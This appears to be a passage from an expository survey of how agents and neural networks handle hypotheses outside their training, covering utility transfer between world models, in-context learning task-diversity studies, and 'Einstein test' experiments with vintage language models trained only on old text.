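He proposes translating between the models and carrying the utilities across. The method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action the agent can take, a table T gives the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state. Another table, A, gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. The old model's tables are T₀ and A₀, and the new model's are T₁ and A₁.

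The method looks for two translations. One, φ, turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old model. The other, which we can call ψ, goes from old to new. A good pair should let the agent use either model to imitate the other. For example, it could start with a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the answer back. The result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The method therefore chooses φ and ψ to minimize

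Σ D(T₁‖ψT₀φ) + D(A₁‖A₀φ) + Σ D(T₀‖φT₁ψ) + D(A₀‖A₁ψ)

where D adds up the Kullback-Leibler divergences for the separate states and the sums run over the actions. (The formula as printed has an extra translation in each of the sensor terms. This seems to be a slip, since the tables would then have the wrong dimensions to compare.) The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states to which φ assigns it.

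De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. It believes that the corridor has four squares, it can step left or right, and its sensors register only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five squares. A program that started with random translations and improved them step by step found several different solutions. The best from ten runs was

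| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The fifth square gets a utility of 1 and the rest get 0, so the agent still goes to the right end. If the four old squares had utilities of 0, 10, 20 and 30, the five new ones would get about 0, 10, 15, 20 and 30. Both answers seem sensible.

The corridor is an easy case because the two models have nearly the same structure. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions, and it leaves open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths.

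A more basic difficulty is that the translation depends only on how states behave and what the sensors register. Suppose the agent wants to guard a real painting, and its old model also contains a forgery that behaves identically and that its sensors can't distinguish from the original. Swapping the two would not change the divergences, so the method could transfer the painting's value to the forgery. The method also assigns utilities even if the goal no longer makes sense. An agent that valued keeping ghosts out of a house would get a utility for every state of a model without ghosts, although it might do better to drop the goal.

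De Blanc suggests that a programmer could specify many possible models and have the agent's goal translated into all of them before turning the agent on. The agent would then start with a complete utility function, but only for those models. Macé and colleagues raise the corresponding question for commitments, whether an agent should be open-minded about its values as well as its prior, but leave it unanswered.

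## Training a network to handle tasks outside its training set

An ideal network trained only on coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.6 never learns to forecast a fair coin. But a real network can sometimes learn to handle tasks left out of its training set if that set contains enough different tasks, even though it would score better in training by specialising in the ones it was given.

### Two reference predictors

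In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to solve linear regression problems in context. Each task is a list of eight numbers, w. Each input x is also a list of eight numbers, and its output y is the weighted sum w·x plus random noise with variance 0.25. The network sees up to 16 input-output pairs from the same task and predicts each output from the examples before it.

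Before training, the researchers drew M tasks from a bell curve centred on zero. Every training sequence used one of those M tasks, with fresh inputs and fresh noise. They then tested the network on new tasks from the same bell curve and compared its predictions with those of two exact Bayesian predictors:

- **The Bayesian average over the training tasks** starts by giving each of the M tasks a probability of 1/M. Its estimate of w is an average of the M training tasks, with task i weighted in proportion to exp(−Sᵢ/2σ²). Here Sᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that task i makes on the examples so far, and σ² is the noise variance.
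- **Ridge regression** has the whole bell curve as its prior. Its estimate of w is (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds the inputs so far, y holds the outputs and I is the identity matrix. This is the ordinary least-squares fit, pulled slightly towards zero.

The first has the lowest possible average loss on the training tasks, and the second has the lowest possible average loss on new ones.

In one dimension, a task is just the slope of a line through the origin. Suppose the training tasks are slopes of 1 and −1, and the true slope is 3. The predictors see one point without noise, y = 3 at x = 1, but still assume a noise variance of 0.25. The slope of 1 misses the point by 2 and the slope of −1 misses it by 4, so their weights are in the ratio

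e^(−4/0.5) : e^(−16/0.5) = e^24 : 1

or about 26 billion to one. The Bayesian average therefore predicts almost exactly 1 for the next output at x = 1. Ridge regression predicts 3/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4. The table shows what happens if the same point keeps appearing.

| Points seen | Bayesian average | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2.93 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 2.99 |

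The Bayesian average behaves like the two-hypothesis coin agent and concentrates its weight on the nearest slope on its list. Ridge regression approaches a slope of 3 without having that slope listed in advance.

### The task-diversity threshold

With up to about 2^6 (64) training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' network performed like the Bayesian average. The network was close to optimal on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it performed less like the Bayesian average and more like ridge regression. Its predictions on new tasks improved, while its training loss stayed above the lowest achievable value.

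To test whether the network had trained too briefly to memorise so many tasks, the researchers kept the tasks the same and trained on more sequences from each. The extra data moved the network away from ridge regression when there were between 2^10 and 2^14 tasks, and closer to it when there were 2^15 or more. The task-diversity threshold, where the direction changes, therefore lies between 2^14 (16,384) and 2^15 (32,768) tasks. A standard training run had 128 million sequences, so even with 2^15 tasks the network trained on about 3,900 sequences from each.

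The network did more than memorize approximate versions of its training tasks. Raventós and colleagues replaced each task in the Bayesian average with a small cloud of similar tasks, choosing the cloud size that gave the best results on new tasks, and the network still beat this smoothed average. They also tested tasks halfway between pairs of training tasks. With 2^5 training tasks, the network did no better on these than the Bayesian average, but with 2^15 it matched ridge regression.

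The threshold number of tasks rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 2^14 in 8 dimensions to 2^16 in 32. The number needed to cover the space of possible tasks evenly would grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

The design of the network and its training also mattered:

- Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training, lowered the threshold but made performance worse.
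- A smaller network, with 4 layers instead of 8 and half the width, had a lower threshold, between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks. Making this network wider or deeper raised its threshold. Widening the larger network had no effect.

A larger network may therefore need a more varied training set before it stops specialising.

Raventós and colleagues call the network's behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because it departs from the best predictor for the training distribution. The behaviour still closely matches Bayesian prediction with a different prior, the bell curve from which they drew the training tasks. When they drew the tasks from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the network instead approached the best predictor for that distribution. It had therefore learned something about how the tasks were distributed, and was not just applying ridge regression in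 every case.

### Why training settles on the general solution

Training sometimes produces the general solution even though it has a higher training loss than the memorising one. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) explains this as a preference for simple predictors. A program for the memorising solution, the Bayesian average, has to list every training task, so it gets longer with each one, while a program for the general solution, ridge regression, needs only the formula.

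They treat training itself as a kind of Bayesian learning that chooses between the two predictors. After N training steps, the log odds for the memorising predictor over the general one are

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − C

where ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's loss is on the training tasks, C is the penalty for its extra complexity, and α and γ are constants that depend on how the network learns. Early in training, C dominates and the general predictor is ahead. Later, the first term can overtake C, and the network starts to memorise. This happens at

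N = (C / γΔL)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the penalty would make the general solution last four times as long. More tasks also make the two predictors more alike, which reduces ΔL. If ΔL halved as well, the general solution would last sixteen times as long.

Wurgaft and colleagues estimated each predictor's complexity by compressing its code and data, then fitted three constants to a set of 11 training runs. For linear regression, their formula accounted for about 97% of the variation in the network's predictions. The fits were similarly close when the network had to predict draws from urns of coloured balls or classify items. But the length of a compressed program is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a transformer to implement the predictor, which they call a crucial limitation.

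They also dispute the claim that networks above the threshold keep moving towards the general solution. In the urn experiments, even networks trained on many tasks drifted slowly back towards memorising. Raventós and colleagues trained their smaller network four times as long as usual and saw no reversal, but they could have missed a slow enough drift.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, find two thresholds. Their tasks are Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them. They trained two-layer transformers on K chains:

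- With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them and never learned the best general method.
- With more than 94 but fewer than an estimated 7,000, it learned the general method and later went back to memorising.
- Above 7,000, they expect it to keep the general method indefinitely.

The upper figure of 7,000 chains is an extrapolation. The time before the network returned to memorising grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it would be four times as long with 6,000 chains as with 5,000. Gibson and colleagues link the 7,000 limit to how many chains the network can store.

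They attribute the lower threshold to a race between two circuits, groups of network components that work together. The general circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and counts what followed them. The memorising circuit identifies which training chain the sequence resembles and retrieves that chain's probabilities. Whichever circuit predicts better early on gets more influence over the output, and training then improves it faster.

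To test this, Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the general circuit without changing the network's design, and the lower threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of each chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. The first change made neither predictor more complex, so a preference for simplicity can't be the whole explanation, and the speed at which the network can learn each method also matters.

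Much simpler models show the same contrast. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), the training loss always falls, but the loss on new tasks rises when the model trains on 10 tasks and falls steadily when it trains on 100.

### New kinds of function

A line with a slope of 3 is a new task for a network trained on other slopes, but it is the same kind of function. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested networks on different kinds of functions in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* They trained separate GPT-2 models, which are early and fairly small transformers, on linear functions, quadratic functions and the outputs of small neural networks, then gave each model examples from the two classes it hadn't been trained on.

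Each model behaved as though it were fitting a function from its own training class to the new examples. With enough examples, its error approached that of a function from that class fitted by gradient descent, the standard method of reducing an error by adjusting numbers in small steps. The linear and quadratic models also made especially large errors when the number of examples equalled the number of input dimensions, 20. Least-squares fits have the same known weakness, so these errors are good evidence that the two models were fitting functions from their own classes.

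A one-dimensional example shows why more data may not help. Suppose the true function is y = x², and a ridge predictor restricted to lines through the origin is trained on the points (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Fitting the first point exactly requires a slope of −1 and fitting the second requires a slope of 1, so the predictor's slope is 0. At x = 2 it predicts 0, but the true value is 4. Adding more pairs of points at x and −x leaves the slope at 0.

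Wang and colleagues then trained a model on all three classes and tested it on four new kinds of function, including square roots and cubics. On each, it did about as well as the best single-class model, which was always the one trained on small neural networks. They conclude that in-context learning selects the training class that best fits the examples and looks for a good solution within it. Training on more varied tasks from the same class didn't enable their models to learn other classes.

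This is compatible with the threshold result. Past the threshold, a network can fit slopes it has never seen, but Raventós and colleagues tested it only on linear functions, like those in training.

The evidence from full-sized language models is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-3-8B examples in which the answer to a simple question, such as a word's antonym, was spelled backwards. The model tended to reverse the word in the question instead of the answer. They suggest that it did this because the task was more familiar, but reversing the given word also takes one fewer step.

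### Leaving out part of the task space

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same bell curve as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), Goddard, Smith and colleagues left a whole region of tasks out of training. Each task is a linear function of ten inputs, and its weights form a vector of length 1, so each task is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The researchers drew the training tasks only from a cap around one pole. They varied the angle from the pole to the cap's edge from 15° to 180° and gave the network 50 examples per task.

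When the cap's half-angle was below about 120°, the network did well inside the cap and poorly outside it. Above that, it did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noise of variance 0.25, the transition came at about 135°.

A Bayesian predictor whose prior covers only the cap cannot infer a task outside it. If the cap ends at 120° and the true task is at 175°, the closest it can get is a task near the edge, about 55° away. Its average squared error is then about 0.85, compared with 1 for always answering zero. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more beat the Bayesian predictor for their own cap on tasks near the opposite pole, but only those above the transition did well there.

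Goddard and colleagues found the transition at about 120° in both three and ten dimensions. A 120° cap covers about 94% of the sphere in ten dimensions, which leaves the network little to generalise to, but only 75% in three. The number of layers didn't affect the transition angle either.

Specialising also does little to reduce the training loss when the cap is large. Without noise, ten examples are normally enough to determine all ten weights. Ordinary least squares is then as accurate inside the cap as a predictor restricted to it, and it also works outside. Restricting the prior helps only with the first few examples. Goddard and colleagues found that networks trained on small caps beat least squares when given few examples.

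A further 480 networks varied in both the size of the cap and the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048. Networks with too few tasks did poorly on new tasks even inside the cap. With many tasks, networks trained on a small cap generalised only within it, while those trained on a large cap generalised everywhere. The number of training tasks is therefore not an adequate measure of diversity by itself, because a network may learn less from a million nearly identical tasks than from a thousand varied ones.

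*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) partly supports this in theory. It shows that when tasks are drawn from low-dimensional subspaces, diverse training tasks can let a network generalise to regions with zero probability density in training. Generalisation still depends on the shape of the gap in the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments by Hill, Eyre and Creager in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to all those in training.

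### A trade-off in choosing the training tasks

A designer could avoid leaving out regions of the task space by regularly training on unusual tasks. Azizian and Hasan show in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2026, first released in October 2025) that this has a drawback. They compare task distributions with the same variance but different tails, where a heavier tail makes extreme tasks more likely.

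For an ideal Bayesian network with a prior density π over tasks, they prove that after T examples the expected error in identifying the true task θ* is at most about

(constant / T) × log(1/π(θ*))

plus a term that hardly depends on the prior. Suppose the task is a slope ten standard deviations from the average. For a bell curve, log(1/π) is about 51. For a heavy-tailed alternative, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, it is about 9.7. The bound therefore falls to a given level with roughly a fifth as many examples, if we ignore the other term.

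Drawing training tasks from a heavy-tailed distribution has a drawback when the number of tasks is limited. The sample contains a few extreme tasks, and which ones it contains depends heavily on luck, so the network needs more tasks to learn the distribution reliably.

Azizian and Hasan trained transformers on linear regression with up to 64 examples per task, drawing the tasks from a normal distribution or from t-distributions with 3, 5 and 10 degrees of freedom. When every training sequence had a new task, the normal distribution gave the best results on ordinary tasks, and the heavier-tailed distributions gave the best results on tasks far from the average. The advantage of heavy tails disappeared when they trained on a small fixed set of tasks.

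Tasks whose examples depend strongly on one another also needed a larger training set. Cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error on new tasks for one family of random processes with long memories, but hardly changed it for a version with weaker memory.

In theory, if a task has zero density under the prior, an ideal Bayesian predictor's error on it does not go to zero, however many examples the predictor sees. Goddard and colleagues' networks were not bound by this limit because they did not become ideal Bayesian predictors. A designer can't count on that, so it is safer to include some unusual tasks in training.

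### Predicting a network's failures from its prior

In *Learning Source Structure* (October 2026), Feder and Urbanke draw new parameters for every training sequence instead of using a fixed list of tasks, so the network can't memorise tasks and can learn only what the sequences have in common. They then calculate what an exact Bayesian with the training prior would do and compare the trained transformer's behaviour with it.

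In the simplest case, one network trained on coins with biases of 0.2 and 0.8, and another on coins of every bias. On new coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, the first network's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The exact Bayesian calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits.

A harder test uses data from outside the training family. In training, each token stands for a pair of symbols, and each symbol follows its own independent Markov chain. Each position has eight possible symbols, so there are 64 tokens. The researchers then shuffle the labels of these tokens without giving the network the new mapping. The next pair may now depend on both current symbols together, but a Bayesian with the training prior can still fit only two independent chains.

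For example, suppose a device repeats the pairs 00, 01, 10, 11 in order. Each pair determines the next. The second symbol alternates, so its own chain predicts it perfectly. But the next first symbol is equally often 0 or 1, whatever the current first symbol is. A predictor that treats the positions separately therefore loses one bit per pair, however long the pattern lasts.

For one set of shuffled sources, Feder and Urbanke calculated that this permanent loss should be 2.237 bits per token. After 1,024 tokens, the exact Bayesian's loss above the unavoidable minimum was 2.299 bits and the transformer's was 2.309. The transformer showed no sign of finding the dependence absent from its training.

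In another test, one or both chains changed without warning after 256 tokens. The calculation implies that two changes should add twice as much loss as one, or 0.345 bits per token in the reported case. The measured increase was 0.350.

The networks also predicted sensibly after a token's first appearance in a sequence, using what had followed other tokens. Their performance was within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor's. In the training family, some tokens tend to be common after every other token, so ordinary conditioning explains these predictions without supposing that the network invented a hypothesis about the new token.

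The networks in these experiments had at most 26 million weights, and all the data were artificial. Feder and Urbanke caution that matching a Bayesian's losses doesn't prove a network computes probabilities the way a Bayesian does. They expect the match to break down when the training data are not fresh draws from a stable family, as in Raventós and colleagues' experiments.

### New hypotheses or a wider prior

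When a network trained on tens of thousands of slopes handles a slope it has never seen, it may have added that slope to its hypotheses, or training may have given it a prior that already covered the slope.

The case for a wider prior is that the weights are frozen when the new examples arrive, so the network's response to every possible set of examples is already fixed. Above the threshold, that response is close to ridge regression, which is conditioning with a bell curve as the prior. A bell curve covers a slope of 3 before any example arrives, so the network only has to shift probability towards it. Feder and Urbanke's results support this reading, because they could calculate from the prior where the network would succeed and where it would keep failing.

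The argument that training added hypotheses starts from the training distribution, which gave positive probability to M tasks and zero to all others. An exact Bayesian with that distribution as its prior could never infer a new slope. After training, the network's predictor covers a continuous range of slopes, so it can use hypotheses that the training distribution excluded. Training included only the M tasks, so this ability did not come from rewarding success on new ones.

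The learner is the frozen network in one case and the training process in the other. The frozen network conditions on a prior that training has already widened, though only within what the architecture could compute. In Perfors's terms, the general predictor was in the architecture's latent space, and training constructed it.

It is also unclear what counts as a hypothesis in such a network. The general circuit that Gibson and colleagues found tallies what followed each state and contains no list of possible Markov chains. Its tallies lead to the same forecasts as conditioning over all possible chains. We attribute a wide hypothesis space to the network because of its forecasts, even though it may not represent any of those hypotheses separately.

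Goddard and colleagues' intermediate networks, trained on caps between 45° and 120°, are the hardest to describe as having a wider prior. Outside the cap, they did better than the cap's own Bayesian predictor but still made large errors after 50 noiseless examples. If their prior gave any density to the region around the true task, exact conditioning would have identified the task long before then. To fit both results, the prior would have to extend beyond the cap but stop short of the test tasks. Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior, if any, would explain their results.

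A partly specialised network could provide another test. Wurgaft and colleagues describe such a network as a blend of the memorising and general predictors, with weights that depend on training and not on the examples in the input. Suppose the weights are equal, and the network trained on slopes of 1 and −1 sees y = 3 at x = 1. The blend predicts

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7

A Bayesian that gave each of the two priors a probability of one half would also weigh each by how well it explains the point. The bell curve makes the point about 73 times as probable as the two slopes do, so this Bayesian would predict about 2.38. A network that answers 1.7 is not conditioning on a single wide prior. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula only on sequences from the training tasks, where such large conflicts between the priors would be rare.

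One could test whether a network adds hypotheses after training by freezing its weights and giving it a very long sequence from outside the family it learned. If the network only conditions on its prior, its loss should level off at the value calculated from that prior, as it did in Feder and Urbanke's test. A later fall below that level would suggest that the network had found a new hypothesis.

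The prior might still have given the right hypothesis a tiny probability, in which case the timing of the fall should follow from the prior. Suppose a network that mostly expects coin biases of 0.3 and 0.6 gives 0.5 a prior of 2^−20. A fair coin takes about 34 tosses on average to provide one bit of evidence for 0.5 over 0.6, so the fall should come after about 680 tosses. The number of tosses should vary between runs, but the fall should always come when the evidence reaches about 20 bits. If the timing were unrelated to the amount of evidence, a hidden prior would be a poor explanation.

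### Updating the weights at test time

A network that keeps adjusting its weights during use is no longer limited to the prior it had at the end of training. Suppose the predictor with slopes of 1 and −1 stores them as adjustable numbers. After seeing y = 3 at x = 1, it changes the nearer slope by gradient descent on the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap between the slope and 3. The slope goes from 1 to 1.4, then to 1.72, and reaches about 2.79 after ten steps, whereas conditioning alone would have left it at 1.

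The predictor has gained a hypothesis but lost the slope of 1. An agent that adds a hypothesis should decide how to assign probabilities, but here the new slope just took over the old one's entire prior probability. If the predictor then conditions on the same point again, it counts that evidence twice.

Fitting a single point closely is also risky when the data are noisy. Ridge regression stopped at 2.4 because some of the distance to 3 could have been noise, but gradient descent on this one point would continue to 3 unless something stopped it. The weight updates can therefore produce new hypotheses before there is enough data to justify them.

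Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of what weight changes can add. They gave Llama-3-8B a task in which a random mathematical rule assigned one of ten labels to each word. Using only the examples in its input, the model scored close to 10%, the rate for random guessing. A GPT-2 model trained on this kind of task learned to do it well, so the task was learnable and Llama's failure was at least partly due to its training. But because the GPT-2 model was trained separately on many sequences, its success doesn't show that Llama could have learned the rule by updating its weights on the examples in one input.

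Updating a network on a single task also means training it with the lowest possible task diversity. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, more training on too few tasks made networks worse at new ones. A network that updates its weights to learn a slope of 3 may therefore become less able to learn the next slope from examples. A designer can protect that general ability by restoring the original weights after each task, but this erases what the network learned about the slope of 3. Mixing the new task with many others during the updates could preserve both, if the designer still has a varied set of tasks.

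## Testing whether a trained system has formed a new hypothesis

If someone asks a language model why Mercury's orbit shifts, it may answer that mass curves space and time. The answer is right, but every modern model has read it many times, so it is no evidence that the model can form a hypothesis. A test of that ability has to secure four things:

1. The hypothesis was absent from the training data.
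2. The prompt doesn't supply it.
3. The answer is more than matching words, so the system connects the hypothesis with its consequences.
4. The system can use the hypothesis on fresh cases.

A modern model told to pretend that it is 1911 has still learned about relativity in training. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) point out in *Time Machine Experiments* that such instructions do not reliably keep later knowledge out of the model's answers. A more promising approach is to train a model on text that doesn't mention the discovery.

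### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said a system that succeeded would have artificial general intelligence, which he defines as the full range of human cognitive abilities.

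The cutoff date of the training data makes a big difference. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that the Sun bends starlight. A model trained on all the physics known in 1911 would therefore start with one of his central assumptions. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that even Zahavy, who doubts that language models can invent such assumptions, concedes that a model could probably derive general relativity from them.

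Five researchers published a fuller version of the Einstein test in May 2026. It would run roughly as follows:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough and collects the knowledge available before it, leaving out everything later.
3. The team tells the system which problems the scientists of the time were trying to solve.
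4. The system can ask for experiments. The team supplies the results if the experiments were possible at the time.
5. The run ends when the system commits to an answer or gives up. It passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

The system must request experiments, so it has to choose what is worth measuring. Ending the run at its first committed answer prevents it from succeeding by making hundreds of guesses. Checking for formal equivalence is also much stricter than looking for the right words.

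The third step is the weak point. The proposal warns against guidance that highlights what later turned out to matter, but its example for special relativity is to ask the system to explain time dilation. Nobody had measured time dilation when the theory was published in 1905, and the first direct measurement came in 1938. A prompt that mentions it therefore gives the system one of the theory's strangest predictions, that moving clocks run slow.

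A failure would also be hard to interpret, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to find general relativity, though they could all form hypotheses. We would learn more about systems less capable than Einstein by testing them on smaller discoveries.

The test could also ask a system for a discovery that nobody has made. In 2025, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made the related suggestion of testing a model on a discovery too recent for it to know about. The answer is absent from the training data in both cases, but only Wolf's test has a known answer to check the model's against. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) describes an 83-page preprint on quantum gravity that the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran wrote with extensive help from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Other physicists disagree about its value, and it would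 be difficult to say which of its ideas came from the model.

### When the prompt gives part of the answer

A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. Michael Hla trained one called GPT-1900, which has 3.29 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. He then used it for a small version of the Einstein test.

His model page *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes the training. After the general text, the model was trained on more physics texts and then on answering physics questions. Reinforcement learning then used observations that nineteenth-century physics cannot explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal only above a certain frequency, however bright the light is. The model had to reason about why the old physics failed, and some of the prompts listed the classical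 assumptions. A modern language model judged the answers.

Hla reported partial successes but had doubts about them. According to the page, this version has a physics score of 0.58, and a later version did better. The page doesn't explain the scale.

Listing the assumptions in the prompt reveals much of the answer. Suppose a model is given ten assumptions, one of which is false, and told that an experiment contradicts them. If it picks one at random and denies it, it will be right 10% of the time, and it has an 81% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Physicists in 1900 had no such list, and much of Einstein's achievement in 1905 was to notice that everyone was assuming a universal time.

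The judge can also supply the answer. A pass-or-fail judgement carries up to one bit, so 20 judgements can be enough to single out one idea in a million. If the judge rewards answers that sound like quantum theory, the model can learn to give them without having read any quantum theory. Its training data in the wider sense then includes the judge's knowledge of modern physics. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) add in *A Language Model from 1913* that GPT-1900 learned to follow instructions from answers that modern models had written freely.

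Yakura and colleagues therefore require that the historical boundary hold in the system people use, not only in the base model. GPT-1900 after reinforcement learning doesn't meet that standard. Testing the base model on the same observations, without a list of assumptions, would be more informative, though the model may be too weak to give a coherent answer.

Hla also released a related model of the same size. On the page *GPT-1905*, under the name mhla, he writes that it trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905, which cover Planck's early work and Lorentz's theory of the electron but not special relativity. The two models trained on different amounts of text, so comparing them would not isolate how much the extra five years help.

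### Programming without having heard of computers

A programming language is a better target than quantum theory for a small model, because the tasks range from trivial to very hard and a computer can check the answers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) tried this in *Introducing talkie* with a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases.

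They showed the model a few programs in Python, a language that appeared in 1991, and asked it to write new ones. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. Vintage models did far worse than modern models of the same design, whose training text included code, but the vintage models improved slowly as they got larger. All their correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to the examples.

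In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. The model copied the line that shifts the letters and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions.

That may be so, but the evidence is weak. The line contains four arithmetic operators. A program that copied it and replaced one operator at random with one of the four other common ones would be right once in 16 tries on average. In 100 attempts, it would succeed at least once 99.8% of the time. Knowing how many of the 100 attempts succeeded would be much more useful than knowing that at least one did.

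A new case could also distinguish understanding from a lucky edit. Suppose the example function doubles a number and adds three. Its inverse subtracts three and then halves the result, so the model would have to invert each step and reverse their order, which it can't do by changing a single sign.

The experiment does very well at ensuring that the hypothesis was absent from the training data, since hardly anything in a text from 1930 resembles Python. The examples in the prompt supply the notation, but that is fair if the hypothesis under test is what a new program should do. So far the solutions are too close to the examples to count as more than matching, and the experiment is mainly useful as a method that researchers could extend with stronger vintage models.

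### Leaked knowledge

Keeping later text out of a vintage model's training data is difficult. A smaller version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Some leaks come from modern introductions and footnotes in old books, and some from misdated books. Converting scanned pages into text can also cause leaks. Levine and colleagues found that modern AI transcription tends to insert modern facts. Older transcription software doesn't, but it makes so many errors that a model trained on its output learns only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raises this to about 70%.

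Luo and colleagues took more precautions with TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913. They filtered out library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes. They also built the model's token vocabulary from the old text, since a modern vocabulary would contain modern words. When they trained it to answer questions, they allowed only answers made of words from a historical source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

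Some later text still got into the training data. Output from one version correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic, and output from an earlier version described the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues identified two long-running series as likely sources, *Mineral Resources of the United States* and the *Journal of the House of Representatives*. The library catalogue listed volumes under the year their series began, 1882 and 1789 respectively, so later volumes passed the filter.

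The filter has to be very strict. TypewriterLM's training text contains 54 billion tokens, so if one in a million came from after the cutoff, the text would include 54,000 such tokens, or about 40,000 words, enough for a short book on relativity.

Luo and colleagues looked for leaks in two ways. One measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of historical events:

bits per byte = (−ln probability of the text) / (ln 2 × length in bytes)

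For TypewriterLM's base model, the average was 1.24 for events before the cutoff and 1.60 for events after it. The rise shows that the model mostly lacks knowledge of later events. But a single article about Einstein in the training data would barely change an average over hundreds of events.

The other method is to ask the model about each event directly. The model has to give the right year and some correct information that the question doesn't contain. A version of TypewriterLM trained to follow instructions did this for only 6.2% of events before 1913 and 0.1% of events after. If it recalls leaked events as readily as events before 1913, then between 1% and 2% of the later events may have leaked. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event probably appears in fewer texts and is harder to recall.

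By the same strict standard, talkie scored zero for events after 1930, even though Levine and colleagues had already found later knowledge in it. A clean result on a leakage check is therefore weak evidence that a model has no leaks unless we know how often the check detects real ones.

Researchers building models for economic forecasting have a similar problem, but their filters may not suit physics. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) uses a small modern model to remove training examples that mention real people, dates or events, and keeps the ones it classifies as timeless. The statement that clocks run slower near a large mass would count as timeless by that standard, even though it would reveal general relativity.

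### Vintage models are still weak

A model with no leaks in its training data can still reason too poorly for its failures to be informative. Luo and colleagues gave several models a set of grade-school science questions designed to be challenging, on which guessing scores about 25%. GPT-1900's base model scored 23.9%, TypewriterLM's 27.9% and talkie's 35.6%. A modern model with 4 billion parameters, smaller than TypewriterLM and talkie, scored 51.6%. If the first three models failed to discover general relativity, that would be weak evidence about the limits of language models.

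Part of the modern models' advantage comes from the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote everyday reasoning questions in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and the modern model's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same design and amount of computation. Removing questions that nobody in 1930 could have answered roughly halved the twin's advantage.

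The twin differs from talkie in more than its date, since web pages are cleaner than scanned books and cover different subjects. Yakura and colleagues say that no available model differs from a vintage one only in its cutoff. A closer comparison would use two vintage models trained on the same kinds of source, one with a cutoff before the discovery and one with a cutoff after it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes a family called Ranke-4B that comes close to this. The Ranke-4B models have 4 billion parameters each and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946, some before general relativity and some after.

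### Testing models that already know the answer

The alternative is to use a strong modern model and try to stop it from relying on memory. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turn landmark discoveries into puzzles without the usual technical terms and ask models to reconstruct the solutions. This guards against models merely responding to familiar words, but a model that knows the discovery may still recognize it. For example, a model trained on the story of Archimedes could recognize a puzzle about a bath even if the word "buoyancy" never appears. The person who writes the puzzle has also already decided which facts matter.

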